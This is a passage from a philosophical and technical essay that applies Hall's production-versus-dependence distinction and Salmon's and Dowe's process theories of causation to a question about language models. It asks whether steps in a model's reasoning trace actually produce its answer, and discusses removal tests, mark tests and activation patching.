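A reasoning trace can contain a step with the same structure as Billy's shot. Suppose a user asks, "A theatre sold 204 tickets on Monday and 443 more on Tuesday. How many did it sell in all?" If "443 more" means 443 further tickets, the answer is 647. If it means 443 more than on Monday, the theatre sold 647 on Tuesday alone and 851 in all. The model's trace begins with "Here '443 more' means 443 further tickets", and its answer is 647.

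Suppose the network works as follows. The numbers in the question start a plain addition. The phrase "443 more" also tends to activate the comparative reading, and when that reading is active, it suppresses the plain addition and puts 851 first. The clarifying sentence keeps the comparative reading inactive, but it supplies no number and doesn't strengthen the plain addition.

If a researcher deletes the sentence, the model answers 851 instead of 647. So the answer depends on the sentence, but the sentence did not help to produce it. No chain of active components runs from the sentence to the answer, because the only link between them is a reading that stayed inactive. The dependence also relies on the model's tendency to misread the phrase, which was not part of the calculation that took place. Without that tendency, the same addition could run in the same way, and deleting the sentence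 would not change the answer.

A removal test would count this sentence as important and "644" in the earlier example as unimportant, although only "644" supplied something the model used to calculate its answer. The test is accurate about dependence in both cases, but the changed answer does not show that the model built its answer from what the sentence says. A real clarifying sentence might well both block the wrong reading and strengthen the right one, and deleting it would not show which effect mattered.

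### Production, step by step

Hall thinks dependence needs no further analysis because it is just counterfactual dependence between distinct events. He defines production more tentatively, and says he is much more confident in the distinction between the two than in this definition. The definition assumes that the laws are deterministic, that no cause comes after its effect, and that no cause acts across a gap in time. A single pass through a transformer fits these assumptions fairly well if we treat each layer as a moment, since each layer computes a fixed function of the state that the previous layers left.

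The basic notion is that of a sufficient set. Let $S$ be a set of events that all occur at time $t$, and let $e$ be a later event. $S$ is sufficient for $e$ if

$$\text{the laws} \;\wedge\; \text{all of } S \text{ occurs at } t \;\wedge\; \text{nothing else occurs at } t \;\Rightarrow\; O(e)$$

where $O(e)$ means, as before, that $e$ occurs. In reality many other things will be happening at $t$. The supposition that they are not is a way of asking what $S$ could do alone.

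$S$ is *minimally* sufficient if it is sufficient and no smaller part of it is. When a backup is present, there are often two or more such sets at the same time. Hall initially proposes that when there is only one, its members are the producers of $e$ at that time. This gives the right result for the bomber. Suzy's flight would lead to the bombing even if Billy and Enemy were absent, so it is sufficient without the shot. The shot is therefore not in the minimally sufficient set and does not count as a producer.

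The initial idea fails when one event starts both the process that leads to the effect and a threat to that process. The ticket question is such an event. With nothing else in the text, it would lead to 851, so it is not sufficient for 647. The only minimally sufficient set is the question together with the clarifying sentence, so the sentence would wrongly count as a producer.

Hall deals with this by requiring the sets at different times to fit together. Take two times $t_0$ and $t_1$, both before $e$, with $t_0$ the earlier, and let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the unique minimally sufficient sets for $e$ at those times. Each member $x$ of $S_1$ must have its own unique minimally sufficient set at $t_0$, which we can write as $M_0(x)$. Collecting these must give exactly $S_0$:

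$$S_0 = \bigcup_{x \in S_1} M_0(x)$$

The producers of $e$'s producers must be the same events that we find by looking for the producers of $e$ directly. In the ticket example, let $t_1$ be a middle layer at which the plain addition is under way and the comparative reading would not yet have interfered, even if it had been active. $S_1$ contains only the addition in progress. The question alone is enough to start that addition, so tracing back from $S_1$ leads only to the question. But $S_0$ contains both the question and the sentence, so the two results differ and the sentence does not qualify as a producer.

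An event has a *pure causal history* back to a given time if it has a unique minimally sufficient set at every moment in between and all these sets fit together. Events have such histories only in cases without backups or threats, and Hall uses these simpler cases to analyze the rest. An event $c$ is a *proximate cause* of $e$ if both belong to a structure of actual events that intrinsically matches a possible structure, under the same laws, in which the counterpart of $e$ has a pure causal history. An event $c$ *produces* $e$ if a chain of one or more proximate causes leads from $c$ to $e$.

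For a language model, keeping the laws the same means keeping the weights the same. A blueprint is therefore another possible run of the same network, with a different text or with part of its activity blocked.

### The written and the direct route

The definition can now be applied to the sum 204 + 443. There are two routes to 647 at the answer position, and for simplicity let each have two stages:

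| | Layer 8 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Written route | $w_1$: 644 and 3 arrive from the trace | $w_2$: the network has computed 647 from them |
| Direct route | $d_1$: 204 and 443 arrive from the question | $d_2$: the network has computed 647 from them |

The effect $e$ is the model's writing 647.

Suppose first that both routes start but the written route suppresses the direct one midway, so that $d_2$ never occurs. At layer 16, $\{w_2\}$ is the only minimally sufficient set. At layer 8, there are two such sets, $\{w_1\}$ and $\{d_1\}$. $w_1$ would lead to 647 by itself, and so would $d_1$, because without $w_1$ nothing would suppress the direct addition. The answer therefore has no pure causal history back to layer 8, and we need a blueprint.

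For the written route, the blueprint is a run in which the answer position cannot read 204 and 443 from the question. In that run, $w_1$ leads to $w_2$ and $w_2$ to 647, with no competing process. The actual run contains a matching sequence, so $w_1$ is a proximate cause of the answer. For the direct route, the blueprint is a run in which the answer position cannot read the trace. In that run, $d_1$ leads to $d_2$ and $d_2$ to 647. The actual run contains no $d_2$, so it has no matching sequence, and $d_1$ does not help produce the answer.

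Since the token "644" produced $w_1$, it is also a producer of 647, even though deleting it would leave the answer unchanged. The numbers in the question produced the answer as well, because the model used them when it wrote the trace. The second, direct use of those numbers did not contribute.

Now suppose that both routes complete. Hall does not work through symmetric overdetermination in the paper, but his definition implies that both routes helped to produce 647, even though the answer depends on neither. The sets $\{w_2\}$ and $\{d_2\}$ are each minimally sufficient at layer 16, as $\{w_1\}$ and $\{d_1\}$ are at layer 8, so again there is no pure causal history. This time both blueprints have a match in the actual run, because all four events occurred.

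This result doesn't change if we describe the effect in finer detail. In the earlier case, the written route adds 5 to the score for 647 and the direct route adds 4. If $e$ is the event of 647 receiving exactly 9, neither route is sufficient alone. The unique minimally sufficient set at layer 16 is $\{w_2, d_2\}$, which traces back to $\{w_1, d_1\}$. Both routes are still producers, but under this description the effect also depends on both.

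If the direct route had suppressed the written one, the verdicts would be reversed. If later layers had not used the 644, its arrival would belong to no minimally sufficient set, and no blueprint would make it a producer. The definition can thus distinguish structures that deleting text cannot tell apart. Applying it requires knowing the intermediate events, especially whether $d_2$ occurred on the undisturbed run and whether later layers used it.

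### Where the definition strains in a transformer

Hall illustrates his account with diagrams of simple neurons that either fire or do not. A neuron that does not fire is doing nothing, so "nothing else occurs" has an obvious meaning. Activations in a transformer are numbers, and nobody has established which number amounts to nothing happening. Candidates include zero and a component's average over many texts. Hall also assumes that a world in which nothing happens would stay that way, but a transformer still produces a score for every possible next token, whichever number is chosen.

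What counts as a producer can depend on how we interpret "nothing else occurs." Suppose the network writes 647 only if a total reaches 5. The written route supplies 4, and a background component supplies 2 on almost every text, whatever the question. If "nothing else occurs" means the background component is at zero, the written route is not sufficient, and the component joins it in the minimally sufficient set. If it means the component is at its average, the written route is sufficient by itself. Researchers use both conventions for ablation, and neither comes from the theory of production.

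Another definition of production might not avoid the difficulty. Gallow, in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, starts from the idea that one event produces another if an uninterrupted process carrying "non-inertial" states links them. A researcher using this one would still have to decide which activations count as inertial.

Attention causes a problem for Intrinsicness. A head computes a raw score $s_{ij}$ for how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$, and then converts these scores into weights with a function called softmax:

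$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

(Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not an event.) The weights for each position $i$ always add up to 1, so the weight on "644" depends on the raw scores of all the other tokens. Strictly speaking, then, no route through attention is independent of its surroundings. Suppose a head gives equal scores to 644, 3, 204 and 443 and negligible scores to everything else, so that each of the four gets a weight of ¼. The blueprint for the written route requires blocking the two numbers in the question, 204 and 443, which raises the weights on 644 and 3 to ½. The blueprint then contains a stronger transfer of 644 than the actual run did.

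Requiring an exact match would also be too strict for the rocks. Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's, so his throw slightly changes her rock's path. Hall therefore allows an approximate match in his definition of production, but doesn't specify in this paper how close it must be. That seems harmless for rocks, but it may matter for attention, which can shift a great deal.

Kang and colleagues measured such a shift in their digit-editing test, at the step of the form 604 + 40 = 644. When they edited this step, the model's next number followed the change in 21.1% of cases. When they reran the edited texts but forced the network to use attention weights recorded on other, unedited sums, it followed the change in 73.3% of cases. With weights recorded on other *edited* sums, the figure was 14.7%, so importing weights from elsewhere does not by itself explain the increase. Whether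 the same edited number entered the calculation could depend on a pattern of attention that the rest of the text helps to set. This shows that a route through the trace can open or close in response to its surroundings, and a researcher who looks for a blueprint may close the route in the process. It does not show that the model used the original number on an undisturbed run.

One could include the attention weights in the structure that has to match, and hold them at their original values in the blueprint. The match would then be much closer, but the written route would include events that the question partly controls, so the written and direct routes would no longer be cleanly separate.

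Hall himself raises the last difficulty. An AND gate fires only if both of its inputs do. If inputs *c* and *d* fire and the gate then triggers *e*, both inputs plainly seem to have helped produce *e*. But suppose that inside the gate, the signal from *c* alone drives the output, and the signal from *d* merely switches off an inhibitor that would have blocked *c*'s signal. At that level of detail, *d* is a double preventer, like Billy in his fighter. Hall answers that judgements about production are relative to a level of description, which the context supplies. On this view, *d* is a producer of *e* if we treat the firing of the gate as a single event, but not if we describe the gate's parts.

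There could be a gate of this kind behind the line "644 + 3 = 647". At the level of numbers and operations, 644 and 3 jointly produce 647. Inside the network, the 3 might only suppress units that would have blocked the final digit 7. A researcher who studies individual units could then say that the 3 was not a producer, and a reader of the trace could say that it was, without the two disagreeing about any fact. The steps of a trace are about numbers and operations, so it is natural to assess them at that level, but a claim about production should state its level.

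Gallow also notes that adding or removing inessential variables changes verdicts about production. He therefore looks for a more stable relation, and proposes to understand causation as a generalisation of production whose verdicts do not change when such variables are removed. *A model-invariant theory of causation* (2021), the published version of his account, describes a cause as something that transmits deviant behaviour to its effect.

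### Is one concept enough?

Hall expects readers to object that two concepts of causation are extravagant. He agrees that we should look for a single analysis first because that search is easier, but this does not make a single analysis more likely to be correct. He also does not mind if critics prefer to speak of two kinds of causation under one concept. A child's genetic mother, the woman who gave birth to it and the woman who raised it may be three different people, and it matters little whether we call these three concepts of motherhood or three ways of being a mother. Hall insists only that production and dependence have different criteria and need different analyses.

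Others accept the distinction but think that only one of the two relations is causal. The dissertation *Production, not Dependence* holds that to cause is to make something happen, and that dependence belongs to the theory of explanation. Hall grants that production seems the more central notion, since people readily agree that Suzy's throw caused the shattering but hesitate to say that Billy's shot caused the bombing. He still counts dependence as a causal relation because of its role in explanation and decision, and because he sees no other way for omissions to be causes. Henne, in *One Concept of Causation with Paul Henne*, argues instead that experimental work on people's causal judgements supports a single, counterfactual concept of causation.

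For the disputed step, this disagreement is partly about the word "cause". Someone who reserves the word for production can still accept that the answer 647 depended on the clarifying sentence, while denying that this dependence made the sentence a cause. A researcher has to establish the same facts either way, but should report them differently. If causation is production, a removal test with a null result does not show that a step had no causal role.

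Hall's argument is weaker in how it groups the theses. Even if Dependence conflicts with Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness, it does not follow that those three belong together, or that Dependence belongs with Omissions. Hall fully concedes this. He has a strong hunch that omissions can be causes only through dependence, but otherwise treats the division into two as a working hypothesis, the most conservative one left once a single concept has failed. In *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, McDonnell instead distinguishes a notion of cause that ignores what we find relevant or salient from one that takes it into account, and argues that philosophers' puzzles about overdetermination and transitivity come from conflating the two.

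Hall also describes a case that fits neither of his relations. Suzy has a second escort, who would have shot Enemy down if Billy had not. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and the shot still does not produce it, yet many people would give Billy some of the credit. If an impenetrable shield protects Suzy's plane instead of a second escort, the inclination to credit him mostly disappears. Hall tentatively suggests that in the version with two escorts, we hold fixed the fact that the second one did not fire and then ask what would have happened without Billy.

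The ticket example can also take this form. Suppose that without the clarifying sentence, the model would notice the ambiguity later in the trace and still settle on the right reading. Deleting the sentence would then leave the answer unchanged. The sentence did not produce the answer, and the answer did not depend on it, but in the original run the sentence blocked the misreading. So a sentence whose removal has no effect may still have been a working double preventer or a working producer, and a theory with only production and dependence has no settled name for the double preventer's role.

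In *Why Your Causal Intuitions are Corrupt*, Clarke argues that no coherent theory can respect both the typical person's intuitions about preemption and their intuitions about cases in which a threat and its remedy arise together, as with Enemy's alarm clock. Hall assigns such conflicting intuitions to different concepts, but Clarke concludes that intuitions should not decide between theories of causation at all. If he is right, we need to support the definition of production by showing that it is useful, not just that it agrees with our verdicts about Suzy and Billy.

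Several philosophers have tried to explain the same cases with one relation. Hitchcock gives up Transitivity. He argues that when a chain of dependence leads to an absurd result, no active route connects the supposed cause to the effect. Andreas and Günther (2022) give up analysing causation in terms of dependence. They argue that counterfactual accounts solve overdetermination and preemption with a strategy that is bound to give wrong results for switches, which merely redirect an inevitable outcome, and for one kind of double prevention. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes a single underlying causal "stuff" with two levels of discourse about it, which would preserve much of the distinction without two metaphysical relations.

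Other proposals require a cause to satisfy conditions of both kinds. According to *The dual nature of causation* (2018), a process must connect the cause to the effect, and the effect must also depend on the cause in a special sense, relative to a range of possibilities. Beckers and Vennekens make dependence sufficient but not necessary for causation, and production necessary but not sufficient, so any case of dependence must also be a case of production. Since the bombing depends on Billy's shot, they must mean something broader by "production" than Hall does.

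The most recent of these proposals can be tried out on the sum. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, work with structural causal models, which represent a situation as variables linked by equations. Let $T$ be 1 if "644" is in the text, and $Q$ be 1 if the direct addition has started. Let $W$ and $D$ be 1 if the written and the direct route, respectively, arrive at 647, and $Y$ be 1 if the model writes it. If the written route suppresses the direct one midway, the equations are

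$$W = T, \qquad D = Q \wedge \neg W, \qquad Y = W \vee D$$

with $T = Q = 1$ on the actual run. These have the same form as their equations for Suzy's and Billy's rocks.

They require a cause to meet three conditions. First, changing the cause must be able to change the effect. The tester may also set other variables, but only those that the change to the cause doesn't affect, and every variable set must be needed for the result. Changing $T$ doesn't affect $Q$, so the tester may set $Q$ too, and setting both to 0 makes $Y$ 0. Second, a path must lead from the cause to the effect on which every intermediate variable changes and is itself a cause. The path from $T$ through $W$ to $Y$ meets this condition. Third, the alternative value of the cause must not be able to meet the first two conditions itself. $T = 0$ cannot, because putting "644" back gives $Y = 1$ whatever the value of $Q$. So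 "644" is a cause of the answer. The direct addition fails the second condition, because $D$ would be 0 with or without it, so it is not a cause. They agree with Hall on both points.

Lee and Bareinboim disagree with Hall about double prevention. They allow a variable that stays at 0 to be a link in the chain, so a comparative reading that remained inactive can connect the clarifying sentence to the answer, and the sentence would satisfy all three conditions. Their "production" therefore includes cases that Hall introduced the term to exclude. A researcher who wants to know whether a step supplied material for the answer would still need Hall's narrower notion.

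The choice of variables also matters more on their account. Without $W$ and $D$, the model would reduce to the statement that the answer is 647 whether or not "644" is in the text. Lee and Bareinboim argue that no definition that rejects switches as causes could then distinguish them from preemption. An experimenter therefore needs more than a record of texts and answers to tell the two apart.

One of Lee and Bareinboim's verdicts depends on whether the direct addition was already running on the first run, which the original example left open. Suppose that it never starts while "644" is in the text, so that $Q = \neg T$. Deleting "644" then changes $Q$, $W$ and $D$ together. The tester is not allowed to set any of them, so $Y$ stays at 1 and "644" is not a cause. Lee and Bareinboim accept this result and classify such cases as switches. On Hall's definition, "644" produces the answer whether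 or not the direct addition has started, because in both cases the model takes the number from the trace and adds 3 to it.

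## Salmon's and Dowe's process theories, and what a transformer could transmit

Hall's definition of production depends on what some events would have led to if nothing else had been happening, and it is unclear what "nothing else" means in a transformer. Process theories instead define causation as a continuous physical process that carries something from the cause to the effect. Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe developed the best-known versions.

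These theories do best with preemption. In an example from Salmon's *Causality and Explanation* (1997), a stray bullet shatters a window just before a baseball would have broken it. On a process theory, the ball played no part because it never touched the glass, and there is no need to consider what would have happened without the bullet. Taylor's *Unified and Dis-unified Analyses of Causation* (2005) notes that process theories can analyse preemption but have difficulty with prevention, while counterfactual theories have the reverse problem. Kistler's *Metaphysics of Causation* (2025) regards process accounts as suited to causation between particular events, and causal models as suited to causation between types of event. The question about "644" concerns one particular run, so a process theory seems suitable. A researcher could trace the number from the page to the answer and ignore what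 the backup would have done.

### Moving spots and red filters

Salmon counts as a process anything that keeps a consistent character over time, such as a flying ball, a pulse of light or a moving shadow. Only some processes are causal. His standard example is a rotating spotlight in the centre of a circular building. A pulse of light that travels from the lamp to the wall is a causal process. The spot that moves around the wall is a pseudo-process, because each patch of light comes separately from the lamp and the spot at one moment does not cause the spot at the next. Physics needs this distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes*, which Dowe wrote. With a powerful lamp and a distant wall, the spot could move faster than light without violating special relativity, whose speed limit applies only to causal processes.

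In 1984 Salmon used a criterion from Hans Reichenbach to distinguish causal processes from pseudo-processes. A process is causal if it can transmit a mark, meaning a local change to the process. When a beam of light sweeps a spot across a wall, a red filter in the beam turns a pulse of light red, and the pulse stays red all the way to the wall. A red filter held against the wall turns the spot red there, but the spot is white again once it moves on. A car's shadow behaves like the spot. A signpost distorts it briefly, but it regains its shape because that shape comes from the car, not from the shadow a moment earlier.

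For Salmon, an interaction marks a process when it changes one of the process's characteristics. The process transmits the mark from point A, where the interaction occurs, to point B if it shows the changed characteristic at B and at every stage in between, without further interactions. He defined transmission this way because he wanted an account of causal influence that did not appeal to any hidden power.

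*Causality without Counterfactuals* (Salmon, 1994) recounts a case from Nancy Cartwright that made trouble for the criterion. Someone puts a red lens on the lamp a few nanoseconds before the filter at the wall turns the spot red. The spot turns red at the wall and stays red, so it seems to transmit a mark. To exclude the case, Salmon had to add a requirement that the spot would have stayed white if nobody had marked it at the wall. His theory then rested on a counterfactual, which he had hoped to avoid. Philip Kitcher argued that the theory now relied mainly on counterfactuals and could in principle do without the processes.

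Salmon's theory also plainly misclassified some processes. It required that a causal process would continue unchanged by itself, which a sound wave fails to do because it cannot travel without constantly interacting with the air. The shadow of the Sydney Opera House, however, would count as a causal process. It starts the morning closer to the Harbour Bridge than to the Opera House and later is no longer closer to the bridge, which is a lasting change that begins at a particular place.

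Salmon gave up the mark criterion as a definition but kept marking as an experimental method, comparing it to the use of radioactive tracers. He now held that the capacity to carry a mark is only a symptom that a process is transmitting something else. He had earlier described what is transmitted as information, structure or causal influence, but he then adopted Dowe's idea that it is a conserved quantity.

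### Dowe's definitions

A conserved quantity is one whose total stays the same over time in a closed system. Energy, momentum and electric charge are examples. A world line is an object's path through space and time. Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, gives two definitions:

- A *causal process* is a world line of an object that possesses a conserved quantity.
- A *causal interaction* occurs where world lines cross and the objects exchange some of a conserved quantity.

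A thrown rock carries momentum to a window, and the broken pieces take up some of it. A shadow has a shape and a speed but no momentum or energy, so its movement is not a causal process.

Salmon's version is stricter. A causal process must *transmit* the quantity, holding a fixed amount of it at every stage without any interaction that exchanges it. This excludes cases where an outside source keeps supplying the quantity, as the lamp supplies energy to one patch of wall after another. Dowe (1995), in *Causality and Conserved Quantities*, thought possessing the quantity was enough. He excluded the lit patches by arguing that a series of different pieces of wall is not one object. Salmon replied that Dowe had replaced an analysed notion of transmission with an unanalysed notion of what makes something the same object over time.

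Froeyman argues in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* that neither approach offers a new account of what causation is. On this view, the mark theory reduces to a counterfactual theory, and the conserved quantity theory reduces to David Fair's earlier proposal that causation is the transfer of energy or momentum.

### Barriers and chalk

No physical process links a rock that nobody threw to a window that did not break. Dowe therefore denies that omissions and preventers are causes, and calls their relation to outcomes "quasi-causation". Suppose a player bumps a billiard table and a ball misses the pocket. The bump prevented the ball from dropping in, because it interacted with the ball's motion, which would otherwise have caused the drop. If nobody bumps the table and the ball drops, the absence of a bump is a quasi-cause of the drop, because the ball's motion caused the drop and a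 bump would have prevented it. In both cases, quasi-causation is largely the fact that some ordinary causation could have occurred. The clarifying sentence in the ticket example would be a quasi-cause of the answer 647, because it blocked a reading that would have prevented that answer. Dowe's distinction between causation and quasi-causation is close to Hall's between production and dependence, but Dowe reserves the word "causation" for the side that resembles production.

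Jonathan Schaffer objects that Dowe's theory counts a great many ordinary causes as mere quasi-causes. Pulling a trigger, for example, typically moves a catch that was holding back a spring, so it removes a barrier and supplies none of the energy that fires the gun. Dowe himself gives the example of holding someone's head under water, which kills by keeping oxygen out. He replies that people often cannot tell causation from quasi-causation, and seldom need to, because both can serve as evidence, as explanations and as means to an end. In his view, the distinction matters only in metaphysics. Schaffer responds that if quasi-causation does everything we want causation to do, it has a better claim to the name. He adds that Dowe's definition of quasi-causation relies on what would count as causation in merely possible situations, whereas the conserved quantity theory is only about the actual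 world.

Hitchcock raised a different objection in 1995, that connection does not amount to relevance. In the usual illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from James Woodward, a player puts a chalk mark on the white ball, which then sinks the black one. Causal processes and interactions connect the chalking to the sinking, but the chalk does not explain why the black ball went in.

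Dowe answers by requiring a causal thread between specific quantities. Wherever the thread passes from one quantity to another, there must be an interaction in which both change. If a rolling steel ball picks up an electric charge and later hits another ball, the charge is irrelevant to the collision because no interaction links the ball's charge to its momentum. This does not yet cover the chalk example, because someone would first have to redescribe "chalking a ball" as a state of some conserved quantity. Dowe acknowledges that such redescription is complicated even in purely physical cases.

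Salmon conceded more. He compared his network of processes and interactions to a map of a telephone system that shows the lines but reveals nothing about the messages. A connecting process, he now held, explains nothing unless the cause is also statistically relevant to the effect. An event $C$ is relevant to $B$, given background conditions $A$, if

$$P(B \mid A \wedge C) \neq P(B \mid A \wedge \neg C)$$

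This concession brings back the problem of preemption. If the background includes a baseball on its way to the window, the window will break with or without the bullet, so the bullet is statistically irrelevant to the breaking. Likewise, in the disputed case, the model writes 647 with or without "644" in the text. One could leave the ball out of the background, but leaving out the model's ability to add would change the system under study. A better solution is to ask whether "644" is relevant to something earlier than the answer, such as an intermediate state of the network.

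### Energy in the hardware

Taken literally, process theories are about physical quantities, and a model runs on physical chips. A chip moves electric charge and exchanges energy whenever it stores, fetches or multiplies a number, so a chain of processes and interactions leads from the memory cells that encode "644" to the cells that encode the answer. Such a chain also leads to the answer from the cells that encode a comma, because even when an attention head gives a token a negligible weight, the chip normally still multiplies the token's vector by that weight and adds the product to the sum. In the discarded reading, where attention brings over 644 and later layers make no use of it, the chip still carries out all the arithmetic. As in the chalk problem, the physical test therefore cannot distinguish a step that the model used from one that it did not use.

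Schaffer's objection applies here too. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage at the control terminal opens a path for current from the power supply. The input controls energy it does not provide, much as a trigger releases a spring. If removing a barrier is not causation, hardly any number in a computer causes the next one. If it is, or if the small exchange of energy at the control terminal is enough, nearly every number does. Either way, process theories give the same verdict on the reasoning steps a model uses and the ones it ignores.

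Salmon's requirement of transmission without outside supply would even classify the whole calculation as a pseudo-process, because the power supply renews the energy at every stage, as the lamp does for the spot on the wall. But unlike a change to the spot, a change to a number at one layer can alter what later layers receive without any further intervention. The mark criterion therefore gives a better result for computation than the theory that replaced it.

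### The search for a conserved quantity among the activations

One could instead apply the theory to the network's activations and look for something that behaves like momentum. Mueller suggests the state vector as a candidate in LSTMs, an older type of language network, and state space models, a newer one. Both carry this vector from each point in the text to the next, and a researcher could study which components write to it and which erase from it. Mueller leaves the question open for transformers.

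The nearest equivalent is the residual stream, which carries a vector from layer to layer, but that vector is not conserved. Each layer adds to it, and nothing elsewhere decreases to compensate. Transfers between positions are even less like conservation, because attention copies. A billiard ball that passes momentum to another loses what the other gains, but when the answer position copies 644, the vector at the original position stays the same, and any number of later positions can copy it too. Salmon used the same point to answer a counterexample of Hitchcock's, in which a shadow moves across an electrically charged plate. If the shadow were transmitting charge, the charge would have to leave each place as it arrived at the next.

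Attention weights always add up to 1, but softmax imposes that total separately for each head and each position. If 644 receives a weight of ¼, that ¼ is not passed on to anything, and the next layer computes new weights from scratch. Researchers can also divide a final score among the parts of a network so that the shares add up to the whole, but then the total is conserved because they defined the shares that way. The philosopher John Norton warned of this problem in physics, where theorists who are free to choose the quantity can construct one that makes any process they like count as causal. Nothing in a transformer seems to serve as a conserved quantity unless it is defined to be one.

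Without a conserved quantity, one might fall back on bare connection and count a step as a cause if attention links it to the answer. This is far too easy to satisfy. Because an exponential is always greater than zero, softmax gives some weight to every token that a head can see. A token whose raw score is 10 below that of "644" still gets $e^{-10}$, or about one part in 22,000, of the weight that "644" gets. (Rounding can turn the most extreme weights into zero, but this depends on the number format and not on the model's reasoning.)

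Requiring a minimum weight would help only a little. A head multiplies the vector it extracts from a token by that token's weight, so a small weight on a large vector can matter more than a large weight on a small one.

### Information as a substitute

John Collier proposed in 1999 that causation is the transfer of information, a view that Phyllis Illari has also defended. This account suits computers better than one based on momentum, because a source can pass on information without losing it. Establishing that the information came from a particular step is the hard part.

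The usual measure is mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let $Q$ be the question, $T$ the running total that the model has written, and $X$ the vector at the answer position after some layer. Across many sums, $X$ may well contain a lot of information about $T$. But $Q$ determines the correct running total, so the network could have computed it directly from $Q$. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, and found evidence that models often determine their answer before they write any reasoning. Information about the answer in a later activation may therefore have been present before the model wrote the step that seems to supply it.

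An obvious correction is to hold the question fixed and measure what the trace adds. Mutual information can never exceed the uncertainty that was there to reduce, so

$$I(T; X \mid Q) \;\leq\; \text{uncertainty about } T \text{ given } Q$$

If the model always splits the sum the same way and gets it right, the question leaves no uncertainty about the running total. The right-hand side is then zero, and so is the left. By this measure, the trace would transmit nothing, even in a network that takes 644 from the trace and has no other source for it. To get a useful result, a researcher has to vary the running total while keeping the question the same. That means changing the number in the text, which amounts to marking it.

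Information can also arrive without being used, as in the discarded reading. An information account would have to require that the information travel the whole way and change form as the step describes, from a running total into a sum.

### A mark on 644

To run a mark test on 204 + 443, a researcher records the activations while the model processes the original trace, then changes 644 to 654 in both places and records them again, keeping the question, weights and earlier steps the same. At the answer position, just after "654 + 3 =", following the trace now gives 657, while adding the original numbers directly still gives 647.

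Let $h_\ell$ be the vector at that position after layer $\ell$ in the original run, and $h'_\ell$ the vector in the changed run. The mark is the difference between them:

$$\delta_\ell = h'_\ell - h_\ell$$

At the start it is zero, because the token at the answer position is the same in both runs. It becomes non-zero at the first layer where a head brings in something that differs. After that, since each layer adds to the vector,

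$$\delta_\ell = \delta_{\ell-1} + (F'_\ell - F_\ell)$$

where $F_\ell$ and $F'_\ell$ are what layer $\ell$ adds in the two runs. If a layer adds the same thing in both, the mark passes through unchanged. It does not fade by itself, and to remove it some layer must add its opposite.

The researcher has to see the mark change from a difference between 644 and 654 into a difference between 647 and 657. The size of the mark is not enough, because a network that had only detected an error would also show a difference. One way to check is to apply the model's final scoring step to the vector after each layer and compare the scores for the two sums.

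If the model writes 657, the mark has reached the answer. The case in which it still writes 647 is more instructive. Suppose the written route adds 4 to the score of whatever sum it reaches, the direct addition adds 5, and neither interferes with the other. In the original run, both add to the score of 647, which gets 9, while 657 gets 0. After the change, 647 gets 5 and 657 gets 4. The answer is the same, but its lead over 657 has shrunk from 9 to 1. The network read the altered number, added 3 and passed the result to the final scores, where the direct addition outweighed it.

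Kang and colleagues found a similar overlap in GPT-OSS-20B. They looked at the probabilities of the possible next numbers after an edit, not only at the most likely one, and saw that the mechanisms behind the original and altered results were often active together.

The next table shows what the mark should do in each of the four structures that could produce a null removal result, assuming that the change does not itself alter which routes run.

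| Structure on the original run | What happens to the mark | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Working trace | It becomes a difference between 647 and 657 and reaches the final scores | 657 |
| Two active routes | It reaches the final scores and competes there with the direct addition | 647 or 657, whichever scores higher |
| Idle trace | It reaches the answer position but stops before the written calculation is complete | 647 |
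| Discarded reading | It reaches the answer position but never becomes a difference between 647 and 657 | 647 |

Switching whole routes on and off could not separate the first three rows. The mark test can, as long as the assumption holds.

Kang and colleagues' results show how easily it fails, and also how to make it more plausible. In their traces each running total appears twice, once as a result and once at the start of the next step. When they changed only the second copy of 604, the next total followed the edit in 21.1% of cases, the figure given earlier. When they changed only the first copy, it followed in 9.4% of cases, and when they changed both, it followed in every case, even though the equation ending in the first copy was now false. A researcher should therefore mark every copy of a number. The last result is also good evidence about the route, because if direct addition normally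 supplied the next total and the written total were unused, the model should have kept its original output at least some of the time.

It also matters where the mark enters the network. Kang and colleagues edited the second copy alone by patching its activations at one layer at a time. The model tended to follow the edit when they patched a layer from 5 to 19, and mostly kept its original output when they patched earlier or later. They infer that the early layers check the number and flag it as suspect, and that the network then avoids relying on it. They also subtracted, at layer 12, a direction in activation space that makes a model more inclined to correct itself. The share of cases that followed the edit rose from 21.1% to 56.6%. They consider this inconclusive, because edited numbers did not on average show more of this "doubt" direction than unedited ones. Still, a mark introduced in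 the middle layers is less likely to trigger the backup than one introduced in the text.

A mark test compares two runs, so it is a counterfactual method, as one would expect from Froeyman's argument. That was a serious defect for Salmon, who wanted to define causation without counterfactuals, but it matters much less to someone who uses marks as tracers. Cartwright's red lens was a problem because one cannot tell from the red spot alone whether it would have turned red anyway. In a network, the researcher can run the same input with and without the mark and compare every layer. Unlike a removal test, this comparison tests whether each intermediate state depends on the step, as well as whether the answer does.

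A mark can reach the final scores and still mislead the researcher about how the original run produced its answer. Suppose the researcher rewrites the clarifying sentence in the ticket example so that it no longer blocks the comparative reading. The answer becomes 851, but the change reaches the final scores through a component that was inactive on the original run. The researcher must therefore check that the components that carry the mark were also active on the original run.

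The meaning of a mark's disappearance depends on where it happens. If the mark never reaches the answer position, attention may have given the altered number little weight because it appeared wrong. If the mark arrives and then disappears, some layer has added its opposite, which the layer could do only because its own calculation responded to the change. In that case, the network read the altered number and then undid its effect. The original run had no error to undo, so the network may have used 644 in the ordinary way.

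The car's shadow regains its shape after passing the signpost because the car determined its shape all along. A mark on 644 might vanish for the same reason, if the network was already deriving 647 from the question. Or the network may have relied on the question only when it encountered a number that did not fit. To decide between these explanations, the researcher has to check whether direct addition had already produced 647 in the undisturbed run. The case for a discarded reading is strongest when the researcher has marked every copy in the middle layers and the mark stays in the vector to the end without shifting the scores of 647 and 657.

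## What an attribution graph shows about a reasoning step

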